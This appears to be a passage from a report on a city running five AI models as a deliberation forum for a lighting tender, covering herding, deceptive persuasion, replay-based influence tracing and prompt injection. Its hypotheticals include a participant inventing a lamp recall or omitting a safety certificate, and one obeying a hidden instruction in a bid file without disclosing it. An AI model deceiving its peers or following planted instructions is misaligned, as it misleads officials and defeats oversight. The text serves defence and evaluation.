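After storing the blind first answers, the city runs ten fresh copies of each participant, because a single rerun could easily mislead. Each copy gets the two bids, that participant's first answer and the exact instruction that will open the first discussion round, but sees no messages from anyone else. The city then holds the round and compares the participants' answers with those of their copies. The following result is invented.

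| Participant | Blind first answer | Private reruns that switched | After round 1 | Reason given for switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 of 10 | B | The others make a good case |
| 2 | A | 6 of 10 | B | Bid B seems stronger overall |
| 3 | A | 1 of 10 | B | Bid A's price leaves out replacement lamps |
| 4 | B | 0 of 10 | B | |
| 5 | B | 1 of 10 | B | |

The forum started with three participants for A and two for B, and now all five are for B. The private reruns suggest that 0.8 participants (0 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.1) would have switched without any discussion. Three switched, so the discussion probably had some effect.

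Participant 2 usually changes its answer when it reconsiders alone, so its switch reveals little. Participant 3 has given a reason that an official can check against the bid. Participant 1 looks most like it is herding, since it never changed its answer in private and has offered no new evidence. But it may have accepted the point about the lamps without mentioning it. To find out, the city can give that point to fresh copies of participant 1 without any names or vote counts, as in the blind poll described earlier. If the copies still choose A, the number of participants on the other side probably mattered more than the evidence.

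The city should repeat the comparison after every round, adding one more private reconsideration each time, because a participant that has answered four times has had more chances to change its answer than one that has answered twice.

An official also has to check whether a stated reason is true and relevant. Hao and colleagues tried to persuade models to abandon correct answers, using questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted a peer's wrong answer 65% of the time when the peer only asserted it, 78% when the peer added generic paragraphs that never addressed the question, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument. The generic paragraphs lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate from 24% to 12%, but the false argument was the most effective approach on every model tested.

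Even a perfect detector of peer influence would not show whether the influence was harmful. Of the 960 switches that Hao and colleagues attributed to seeing the others' answers, 36% corrected an error and 31% created one. Conveners therefore have good reason to read the transcript closely when a switch is unexplained, but little reason to reverse the vote on that basis alone.

### The convener's own wording and speaking order

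The convener's wording may be causing the switches. On 198 difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when Hao and colleagues asked it to "answer again" and 16.7% when they asked it to "reconsider". If the city used the first wording in its private reruns and the second in the forum, it would mistake the difference for peer influence. Wynn and colleagues told agents to use the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and asked for "an updated answer", which may have encouraged the agents to change their answers.

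A city that tells participants to reach a consensus encourages the herding it has to watch for. This could matter legally because, under the negligence principles described earlier, a convener whose prompt made herding more likely looks more like someone who created a risk than someone who merely failed to notice one.

Speaking order is easier to fix. A cascade can only form when people act in turn, so the city can have all five participants post their first messages at the same time. If later rounds run in sequence, the city can vary who goes first.

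The evidence on how much order matters to models is thin. When Hao and colleagues shuffled the list of other copies' answers, the share of steady answers that switched to a peer's changed by only two percentage points. But all the copies had answered before seeing the list, so the experiment didn't test the effect of speaking order. Bertalanič and Fortuna listed the most confident copies first, and the others matched the first-listed answer almost as often as the majority's. They didn't test a random order, so their results don't show how much position mattered. The city should in any case avoid ranking participants by stated confidence, because Ministral's copies reported an average confidence of 98% in the arithmetic discussions but were right 14% of the time.

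### Remedies and their side effects

Hiding identities takes little effort and might stop participants from deferring to a well-known model, but it won't prevent herding by itself. Hao and colleagues identified the copies to each other only by labels such as "Agent 1", and 29% of the steady answers still changed.

Asking participants to resist pressure has worked less well. Wynn and colleagues told agents they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers and in many cases increased them.

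Hao and colleagues told copies to change an answer only if they could identify a concrete reason it was wrong. Among copies that the answer key showed were right and that were at high risk of being swayed, the instruction raised accuracy from 43% to 57%. A convener has no answer key, so they also tried giving the instruction to the fifth of copies most likely to switch, judged only from information available before the discussion. New errors in that group fell by 1.4 percentage points, but corrections fell by 2.1 points, and accuracy did not detectably improve. The selection method was fairly good at predicting which copies would switch (AUROC 0.80), but much worse at predicting which would switch from right to wrong (0.66). Without a way to tell harmful switches from useful ones, discouraging conformity also prevents some useful corrections.

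Another option is to assign some agents to dissent. Yao and colleagues wrote eight personas, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement, and tested every combination in pairs of agents. Highly agreeable pairs tended to do worst, and the best pairs usually mixed the two types. But the gains were small. On commonsense questions, the best combination raised accuracy from 83.6% to 83.9% for two Qwen agents and from 81.0% to 82.1% for a Qwen and a Llama. These figures overstate the benefit, because the researchers picked the best of 45 and 81 combinations, respectively, after seeing the results.

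What a dissenter argues for may matter more than how it argues. *Not Just RLHF* reports that one voice arguing for the right answer helped against several forms of group pressure, while protective instructions in the prompt did not carry over from one form to another. The city doesn't know which answer is right, so if it orders a participant to oppose the majority, that participant will sometimes have to argue for the worse bid. Bertalanič and Fortuna warn that forced dissent could lead a team to discard sound reasoning, though they didn't test this.

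The city can protect existing dissent rather than invent it. When the blind first answers split three to two, the city can ask one of the two participants in the minority to present its case before anyone sees the count. That participant reached its view independently and has reasons to give. If the first answers are unanimous, there is no dissent to protect, and the city has to find any shared mistake by other means.

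At a minimum, the city should have the panel vote before and after discussion, and report both results. A report of "three to two for A at first, five to nil for B after discussion" would prompt officials to ask what changed, and they could then see which changes of vote had a reason that somebody had checked.

The city could also skip the discussion, let each participant reconsider privately, and then count the votes. This did as well as discussion for Hao and colleagues' group and scored higher than discussion in all six of Bertalanič and Fortuna's comparisons, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. But if only one participant notices the missing lamps, the others never hear about them. To prevent this, the city could circulate each factual claim for the others to check, without saying who made it or which bid that participant prefers.

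## Detecting deceptive persuasion by one participant

Suppose four of the city's participants first favour bid A. The fifth favours B and writes in the first round that the manufacturer recalled bid A's lamps last year because they overheated. The other four then switch to B. If the recall happened, the fifth participant has improved the decision. If it didn't, the participant has either made a mistake or deceived the others, and the city is about to reject a bid for a bad reason.

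### Persuasion, error and deception

All three cases involve persuasion, which means changing other participants' answers. In the second case, the participant also makes a false claim. Deception requires that the participant had reason to treat its claim as false or misleading. "Reason" here means information in what the participant had read or written, so the city can look for it without settling whether a language model can intend anything.

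The clearest evidence of deception is a contradiction between a participant's private and public statements. If its stored notes contain "no recall found" and it then announces a recall, it had reason to think the claim was false. A single mismatch is limited evidence, because models often change their answers without outside influence. The convener can put the factual question to ten fresh copies of the participant with the same documents. If nine find no sign of a recall, the public claim departs from what the model normally concludes. The convener also has to rule out its own instructions as the cause, because in forums that assign each participant a side, some will have been told to argue against their private view.

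A polished argument is weak evidence of what the participant privately concluded. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuaded best when they defended positions they already held, but could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments when they argued the opposite side.

If a participant cites a source that does not exist, such as a recall notice that does not appear in any register, its claim lacks that support. This does not prove deception, because models also invent references by mistake. The evidence of deception is stronger if the participant had a search tool and the tool's log contains no such notice.

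Selective omission is harder to catch because every sentence may be true. Perhaps the manufacturer did recall the lamps but then fixed the fault, and bid A's file includes the new safety certificate. If a participant mentioned the certificate in its blind first answer but only the recall in public, it left out a fact it had already used. To allow such comparisons, the city can ask every participant at the start to list the main facts for and against each bid, and store the lists.

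### When persuasion leads to better answers

The best-known evidence against keeping persuasive models out of a forum is an experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a short story, and a judge who could not read the story chose between them. For comparison, a single model argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, while the judge questioned it.

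| Judge | No help | One advocate | Two opposing debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Model judges became more accurate when two persuasive debaters opposed each other and less accurate when a persuasive advocate argued alone. When both sides were argued, persuasive skill gave more help to the side with the right answer.

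Later studies mostly support the advantage of debate for human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63% to 70% after a debate and fell from 61% to 60% after hearing one advocate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate raised people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41% to 58%, and that a single advocate again produced no gain. Results for its model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. When groups of similar judges deliberated, members of a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than members of a wrong minority switched to the right one, but in diverse groups the reverse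 was true.

Presentation can still sway judges when an opponent argues back. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. The researchers told both debaters not to invent facts, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, such as a preference for longer answers or technical language. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The figure may overstate the usual effect, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six test models. Only 30% of the judges could say which side was using the technique.

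If nobody challenges the recall, the fifth participant is in a similar position to the lone advocate, even though the forum has five members. The city can ask another participant to look for evidence against any new claim that changes votes. Further exchanges may also help when the audience is less able to judge the arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debates to train a model, an extra rebuttal largely made up for a less able judge.

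### Tracing who changed whose answer

The four participants that switched will usually have given reasons, but these may not be why they switched. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions among three copies of the same model, for each of three small open models, with private reconsideration as the control. When a copy changed its answer, the study checked what it would have said if forced to answer before writing any reasoning.

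| Model | Forced answer already matched the new one, after reading peers | Same, after reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49% | 13% |

In roughly half the changes or more, then, one could predict the new answer before the copy had written any justification for it.

Batra and colleagues also split the peers' messages into parts. With Qwen, the reasoning alone shifted the reader's preference more than twice as far as the answer alone. For all three models, describing a peer as having a good rather than a poor track record had more effect on the reader than calling it a professor rather than a member of the public. A convener that labels one participant "most accurate last year" therefore adds to that participant's influence.

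To trace influence in its own forum, the city can replay a round without one participant's message. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats such reruns as the reference standard for whether a piece of information affected an answer. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives the general formula:

effect of an event = result with the event − result after deleting it and rerunning what follows

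In the city's forum, all five participants posted at once in round 1, and the other four moved to B in round 2. The city replays round 2 ten times with every message kept, then ten times with each participant's message removed in turn. In each replay, it counts how many of the other four choose B. These averages are invented.

| Message removed | Others for B, all messages kept | Others for B, message removed | Influence |
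|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 3.7 | 3.8 | −0.1 |
| Participant 2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Participant 3 | 3.6 | 3.7 | −0.1 |
| Participant 4 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Participant 5 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

Participant 5's message accounts for about three switches. The unchanged replays measure noise. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses reruns of this kind to trace failures, and reports each effect with a confidence interval because models give varying results even on identical input. With ten runs, a difference of 0.1 can't be distinguished from noise.

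Participant 5 would have the same score of 3.0 if the recall were real. It would also score highly if it were the only participant to notice that bid A's price left out replacement lamps. We would expect a participant with decisive evidence to have high influence, so an official can use the score to decide which message to examine first, but not to judge whether that message was honest. The city can narrow the search by deleting only the sentence about the recall. If the others then stay with A, the official can focus on checking that claim.

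A low score doesn't clear a participant either. If two participants mention the recall, removing one message leaves the other in place, so both score close to zero. Shah handles steps that interact by using the Shapley value, which averages what each message adds over every order in which the messages could arrive. If either message alone would change the vote, whichever arrives first gets all the credit, so each averages half. In a simulated failure that needed two faulty steps together, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step about zero, close to the true shares, but that test had a known answer and only three steps.

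The simple replay takes 250 model replies for one round, while covering all 32 combinations of five messages would take about 1,600. The city should replay the first round in which anyone could react to the claim. By round 3, the other participants may be repeating the recall themselves, so removing participant 5's latest message would change little. Once they have begun to discuss the claim, deleting a message can also leave replies that refer to something missing, which makes the measurement less clean.

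Asking a model to read the transcript and identify the deceptive participant would take far fewer resources. But Shah cites a benchmark of failed agent runs on which the best such judge picked the exact step responsible for the failure only about 14% of the time.

### A hostile member in a mixed group

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage one bad participant can do. Three models answered a question separately and then discussed it. Some groups were three copies of the same model, and in others a different model replaced one copy. The replacement either answered honestly or had instructions to defend a wrong answer. The table gives the final accuracy of the members that were not replaced.

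| Original members and task | Three copies | With an honest outsider | With a hostile outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B, school arithmetic | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

The study's main measure was the share of changed answers that ended up wrong after the first exchange. For the larger Llama, it was 89% among copies, 35% with an honest outsider and 90% with a hostile one. A hostile outsider looks almost harmless by this measure because nearly all the copies' changed answers were wrong even without one, so the accuracy figures show the damage better.

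The choice of measure also affects the advice. Nilayam and colleagues calculate how likely an outsider would have to be hostile before adding it did more harm than good:

break-even probability = gain from an honest outsider ÷ (that gain + loss from a hostile one)

Their results for the three rows are 98%, 88% and 77%. Applying the same formula to final accuracy gives 59%, 96% and 34%. A convener with reasonable grounds to trust a model from another developer can still justify adding it, but the margin for the weakest group is much smaller than the published figure suggests.

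An honest outsider may also protect a group that already has a hostile member. When one of three Llama copies was hostile, the honest members went wrong on 31% of the problems they had all answered correctly at first. Replacing one of the honest copies with an honest outsider cut this to 6%. Part of the improvement may come from the outsider's own answers, since the 6% figure includes them and the outsider was apparently better at math.

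Making the hostile member's argument more elaborate had no consistent effect in a small test with GPT-4.1. By contrast, in the experiments described earlier, Hao and colleagues found that a plausible false argument persuaded models more often than a bare assertion. Nilayam and colleagues caution that their hostile members made errors anyone could check by redoing the mathematics, and that they did not test truly deceptive attacks. The city's participants can't check by reasoning alone whether somebody recalled a lamp.

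### Checking claims against sources

Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a tool that compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified. They told the judges to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, they point out, a debater could have invented a different story in which its answer was right. The city can similarly require participants to cite a page of the bids or a public document that an official can open. To check the recall, an official could search the product safety register and ask bidder A, which has a strong incentive to provide evidence.

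If the forum's 20 messages contain four factual claims each and a check takes five minutes, an official will need 6 hours and 40 minutes to check them all. The official can use replays to identify the claims that changed votes and begin with those.

A verified quotation can still mislead. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges most often went wrong because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Liu and colleagues' debaters could use only facts from the story, but their presentation still swayed people. An official should therefore read the passage around a quotation and look for evidence on the other side. Liu and colleagues found that judges who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. However, more careful people may have chosen to focus on that evidence.

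Automated checkers also make mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model judging computer code rejected a correct verdict that both debaters supported. The judge had usually invented counterexamples, often with faulty arithmetic. If the city uses a model to check claims, it should require the model to link each finding to the passage it is based on, so that an official can confirm the important ones.

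### The officials are an audience too

A persuasive participant may directly influence the panel of officials, who read what the participants wrote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for pay. After coaching that included practice against the AI, debaters were still 4.1 points behind. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

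AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. People could barely tell whether the claims were accurate, and their sense that the other side had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of inaccurate claims. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) likewise found that models argued for true and false claims with equal success when the listener was unsure, though false claims did relatively worse when the listener was already confident of the truth.

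These participants were members of the public, mostly discussing politics, and the effects on their opinions had largely faded five to ten months later. Officials with the bids in front of them may be harder to sway, although an official who has asked an AI forum for help is likely to be unsure. A procurement decision takes days, so effects that last for months would not fade in time to protect it.

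The city can reduce the risk by limiting the length of messages and giving officials a short list of checked claims before they read the transcript. Each official should record a provisional view before reading the participants' arguments. If the summary presents the case for each bid in turn, half the panel should see bid A first and half bid B, because Liu and colleagues' judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Stopping officials from questioning a single participant in private would also be sensible, since they would again be hearing from a lone advocate.

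### What the convener owes without proof of motive

No court has set a standard for this situation, so what follows is a proposal. Most of the convener's duties to the panel don't depend on participant 5's motive. If the recall never happened, the city should correct the record and rerun the discussion from the point just before the claim appeared, because later messages may build on it. If the recall is real, the city should not limit participant 5's influence, however large.

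When nobody can verify a claim in time, the city can take the vote once with the claim and once without it, and give the panel both results. If the vote is five to nil for B with the unconfirmed recall, but four to one for A without it, officials can see that their decision depends on the recall.

The law of careless statements also puts little weight on motive, since a claim like the one in *Moffatt* does not require an intention to mislead. A consultancy that passed on an invented recall without checking it would struggle to defend itself by arguing that the participant had made an honest mistake or had deceived it cunningly. It would have a better defence if it had checked the claims that decided the vote and marked the rest as unchecked.

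Any evidence of motive in the record matters more when the city decides what to do with the participant afterwards. One false claim is a reason to check the participant's other claims. Repeated claims that contradict its own private answers are a reason to replace it and send the records to its developer. The city should describe the contradiction in those records without saying that the model lied, because the city probably cannot prove that and does not need to.

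## Catching injected instructions in what the forum reads

A false claim that changes the vote may come from outside the forum. Suppose all five participants read bid B's file, which contains a hidden instruction to favour bid B. Four ignore the instruction and choose A in their blind first answers, but participant 3 follows it and chooses B. In round 1, participant 3 writes that only bid B's repair plan meets the city's standard, without mentioning the instruction. Two others accept this claim in round 2, and the forum ends three to two for B.

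The prompt injection has now affected two participants that resisted the original instruction. Deleting it from the file would not undo the damage, because the claim is already in the transcript.

### Why participants trust the file, and then each other

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models are vulnerable to injected instructions. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so it has no built-in boundary between the convener's instructions and a bidder's words. His example is a CV whose hidden text gets the candidate approved for interview.

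Messages between participants arrive as text too. In a workshop paper, *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) found that agents could not reliably tell injected instructions from legitimate messages sent by other agents. A forum adds to the problem because its convener wants participants to take one another seriously. Batra and colleagues cite research in which peers that seemed capable overrode an agent's correct reasoning. By the time participant 3's claim reaches the others, it no longer looks like an instruction, so a model trained to ignore instructions in documents could still accept it as evidence.

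Software that extracts text for a model can pick up text that officials cannot see on the page, so the city could open both files, see nothing odd and still miss an injected instruction. In a small pilot test reported in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) found that such hidden text was at least as effective as visible text. Participants may also read new material after the check, such as search results, a bidder's answers to questions or notes from earlier sessions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) documents injected instructions on real web pages, including one that promoted a job candidate.

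### Does discussion stop the spread?

Discussion can either correct the effects of an injection or spread them. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on groups of five GPT-4o agents with the same attacks on a single agent. In one office task, the user asked only for a change of address, but an injected instruction told the agents to open an unrelated bill requesting payment. The single agent opened the bill but paid nothing. In the group, two of the five agents initially recommended paying, all five did after one round of discussion, and the model coordinating them sent the money. Across the office tasks, working as a group made the attacks' effects worse in 11 of 12 comparisons.

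Groups did better on factual questions, where false documents aimed at the answer succeeded about three-quarters as often against them as against a single agent. In one example, three of the five agents had read false documents and gave the wrong name. A majority vote would have returned that name, but the coordinating model compared the evidence and chose the right one.

Newer models may resist manipulation better. When three of five members deliberately argued for the same wrong answer, GPT-4o groups missed 28% of the questions they had answered correctly without the attack, while GPT-6 Astra groups missed 3%. This comparison didn't test injected documents, so it is only indirect evidence about a tampered bid.

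The spread can be much worse when participants cannot check the original material. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), one malicious agent received misinformation about a news article, while each of the others received only part of the true evidence. The misinformation appeared in 59% of the final outputs. Of the cases that picked it up early, only 13% recovered. Yet GPT-4.1, the model used in these discussions, identified every false item when it had the full article.

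A simple vote can be safer than debate if only one participant is misled. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a single misinformed agent persuaded its peers in debate but was outvoted in a majority vote. When two or three agents were misinformed, debate did better than voting. In the city's case, the blind first answers were four to one for A, so keeping them gives officials a result recorded before participant 3's claim could spread.

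### Defences at each boundary

Paul and Nandy tested four defences on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each, on three models from 2024. The table shows how often an attack made an agent act outside its permitted role.

| Defence | Through user input | Through documents and tools | Through agents' messages | Through the coordinating agent |
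|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in system prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on text entering and leaving each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of communication patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The researchers report that the four defences together cut the overall success rate of attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the last row like the first gives about 3.2%, so one of the published figures seems to be wrong. The rates may also differ from what a typical convener would see, because the researchers refined attacks that failed in early rounds and reported the highest rate among the three models. They warn that attackers who adapt to the defences may succeed more often.

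The defences added only 225 milliseconds to a workflow with 15 messages, or 4.7% of its running time. False alarms would be a bigger problem for a forum than the delay. The text checks had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, and if that applied independently to each of the 20 messages in the city's forum, about 37% of sound forums would have at least one false alarm.

**Separating data from instructions.** The city can label both bids as material to assess and tell participants not to follow any instructions in them. David C recommends such labels to make attacks harder, but they don't enforce a separation between data and instructions. In Wang's tests, labelling did not reduce successful attacks on the two most vulnerable models. Other defences failed because they checked the wrong place. One detector, for example, examined what an agent sent out, but the injected instruction was in what the agent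 read. The city therefore needs to list every route by which text reaches a participant before it chooses a filter.

**Recording where claims came from.** Signed messages had the largest effect on attacks between agents in Paul and Nandy's test. They say this is because an injected instruction cannot forge a signature. But a signature only proves who sent a message, and participant 3 would validly sign its own misleading claim. A forum needs a record of where each claim came from more than it needs signatures, and the page citations suggested earlier would provide that record.

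Wang's logging method matched words in each agent's actions with text the agent had read earlier. It correctly reconstructed the injection's path in all 22 compromised runs. Those injections were explicit and carried a unique code, which made them easier to trace than a claim that participant 3 had put in its own words would be.

**Checking messages between participants.** A checker can screen every message for instructions, unsupported claims and unusual length before passing it on. Paul and Nandy's text checks covered both documents and agents' messages. They greatly reduced attacks through documents, but attacks through messages still succeeded 31% of the time. The city should not assume that a filter that works on bids will also work on participants' arguments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* warns that a checker that is itself a language model may also follow an injected instruction.

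To limit what the five participants read, a separate model could read each bid and enter the price, guarantee and repair times in a fixed form for them. The choice of that model matters because some models pass on injected instructions far more often than others. In Wang's experiment, one agent summarised a web page containing an injected instruction and a second agent read the summary. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek passed the instruction on in all eight of their runs, GPT-5-mini in three of 20, and two Claude models in none of 40.

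A form can also leave out something important, such as the fact that bid A's price excludes replacement lamps. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats* (2026) warns that many defences look effective in tests because they suppress context that realistic tasks need. The city could let participants work from the forms and have an official check disputed points in the original bids. It should also give participants no power to send emails, change records or award the contract.

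The program that distributes messages and counts votes should be ordinary software that never interprets the bids. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues put malicious instructions into the coordinating model's own prompt, the attack succeeded every time.

**Quarantining a participant.** If the checker flags participant 3's message before the others read it, the city can withhold the message and investigate. If they have already read it, two others now share participant 3's view, so removing its vote would leave a two-to-two tie. As with an invented recall, the city should rerun the discussion from just before the message, with a fresh copy of participant 3 that reads a cleaned file. An alarm alone does not show that participant 3 obeyed the instruction, since all five participants read the same file.

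### What a detector may really be detecting

Some detectors use probes that look for signs of injection in a model's activations. In the usual test, a probe has to distinguish moments when an agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked session. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that someone could pass this test without examining the model, because the two kinds of moment also differ in where they fall in the conversation and how much text the agent has just read.

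The researchers built a classifier that used only seven numbers, four about position and three about length. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' scores. A convener that saw only the probes' scores could not tell whether the probes were detecting injected instructions or just picking up position and length.

To find out, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. The position is identical and the rest of the text is nearly so, which leaves little except the injected text for the probe to detect. They also tested harmless notices formatted like an attack, and ordinary requests meant for human readers. The table gives median results for six openly published models, at the default threshold and in applications from the probes' training data.

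| What the agent has just read | Should the probe flag it? | Standard probe | Probe retrained with twins and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack in plain text | Yes | 98% | 96% |
| The clean twin | No | 80% | 17% |
| A harmless notice formatted like an attack | No | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless request to a human reader | No | 90% | 33% |

The standard probes partly detected the injection, since they usually scored an attack above its harmless counterpart (AUROC 0.87), but they also relied heavily on unrelated cues. The retrained probes used the same method with better examples of harmless material. They raised few false alarms in applications they had not seen, but whether they caught more attacks than the standard probes depended on the model and the threshold.

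Without access to activations, the city would have to use a detector that examines text. The researchers tried a simple one, and better training examples brought similar benefits. When they set its threshold on ordinary material from the new application, it caught 87% of the attacks there that had fooled the agent. With a threshold carried over from the old applications, it caught only 38%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) likewise advises measuring false alarms on the material the detector will screen.

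That advice is especially important for bids, which are long and full of legitimate instructions such as "see Annex C" or "send invoices to this address". One detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) scores each short piece of a text and keeps the highest score, so longer texts have more chances to trigger a false alarm. At a fixed threshold, its false-alarm rate rose from 6% for 20-word texts to 31% for 100-word texts.

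Detectors can also miss instructions that contain nothing harmful. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three detectors on harmlessly worded instructions inside ordinary documents, and all three scored them 0.07 or lower out of 1. An instruction to prefer one bidder may look just as harmless.

The city can build its own version of the twin test from old bids by making two copies of each, one with a planted instruction and one with an ordinary request to a human reader. It should vary the position and length of both insertions. Of the three versions, a useful detector should flag only the one with the planted instruction. Even so, about half the alarms from a detector with 87% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would be false if only one bid in 100 contained an injection.

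### Intake checks and continued watching

Screening at intake means checking the bids once, before the forum opens. It takes little effort and can keep an instruction away from all five participants. It cannot catch material that arrives later, and anything it misses must next be looked for in the transcript.

Some warning signs come too late to stop an agent that can act on its own. Wang measured how far each action strayed from the assigned task and found no useful difference until the harmful action itself. The most vulnerable model usually took that action one step after reading the injection. A forum's convener has more time, because participant 3's changed opinion does little harm until the others adopt it or the panel acts on the vote.

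The city can use that time for a live version of the twin test. An official prepares a second version of each bid containing only what is visible on the page. After the participants give their blind first answers, ten fresh copies of each participant read the original files and ten more read the visible versions. If nine copies of participant 3 choose B with the original files but only two do with the visible versions, then before round 1 the city should find out how the files differ. This proposal is untested. It would miss a visible instruction that the official copied without noticing, and a poor copy of a complicated table could cause a false alarm.

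Government guidance supports continuing to monitor after intake. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from Australia's closest intelligence allies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In one scenario, an AI agent manages procurement. Its owner checks the agent's permissions only at deployment, and other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments, while the logs look legitimate. The agencies identify one-time permission checks as a design risk and recommend continuous monitoring.

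Their guidance also suggests combining the agents' logs into one record that people can read, according to Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices*. In July 2026, separate advice from the Australian Signals Directorate on using agents in cyber defence mentioned live monitoring, alerts and a way to interrupt or halt the agents. These documents are guidance, not legislation, and mostly concern agents that can act on other systems, but a court could still treat them as evidence of what a careful organisation should have known.

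### Reasonable care when no complete fix exists

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and that organisations should reduce both its likelihood and its impact. He advises them to distrust any product that claims to "stop" it and any filter that only blocks known phrases. A successful attack is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the convener was careless. It would be harder to defend a convener that let one filter decide everything, or that ignored a clear warning because the files had passed intake.

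For the lighting forum, reasonable care plausibly includes checking the text the models will receive, removing unnecessary access to outside material, storing the blind first answers, and finding the source of any claim that changes votes. The city should also keep complete inputs and outputs, as David C suggests, and record which risks it accepted. The next section covers how strong an alarm must be before the city pauses or stops the forum.

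Sometimes the careful choice is not to use a forum. David C says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good place to use a language model, and the May 2026 guidance would restrict AI agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A forum that advises officials who check its claims is easier to justify than one that signs contracts, but it is debatable whether a major public tender can count as low-risk even with that check.

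### The convener's advantage over the developer

The city received the bids, knows that bidders have a motive to tamper with them, and can ask a bidder to explain an odd passage. It also sees the messages of all five participants, while each developer sees at most the use of its own models. Risks are easier to manage when one organisation runs all the agents, according to *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026). Where Article 26 of the AI Act applies, it also gives the city a duty over input data, though that duty is not specifically about injections.

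This argument is weaker when the problem lies in the model. Only a developer can retrain a closed model to resist injections or run probes on its activations. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic uses such probes across many of its products. A convener can test models before choosing them, but limited tests may mislead it. In Wang's experiments, DeepSeek resisted all 24 attacks delivered through stored notes but followed all eight delivered through tool results, so testing only the first route would have made the model look safe. If a developer knows about such a weakness, or promises protection that the model lacks, the convener's control over the files does not excuse it.

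The convener also loses much of its advantage when it admits material that it cannot inspect first. If participants can search the web or question a bidder's own AI agent, the city no longer knows what they will read. It cannot reasonably check every page, but it is responsible for choosing to allow live access. Its duty is to consider whether the forum needs that access and, if so, to limit and log it.

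## When an alarm should lead to a pause or a halt

If the city's monitor flags the lighting forum after round 2, the alarm is probably false, because compromised forums are rare. The city still can't ignore it, but it can start with checks that take little effort and don't harm a sound forum, and stop the discussion if the evidence gets stronger or a wrong result would do enough damage.

### From a question to a halt

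The table matches each response to the kind of evidence that would justify it. It is a proposal, since no law or standard sets out these steps for forums.

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
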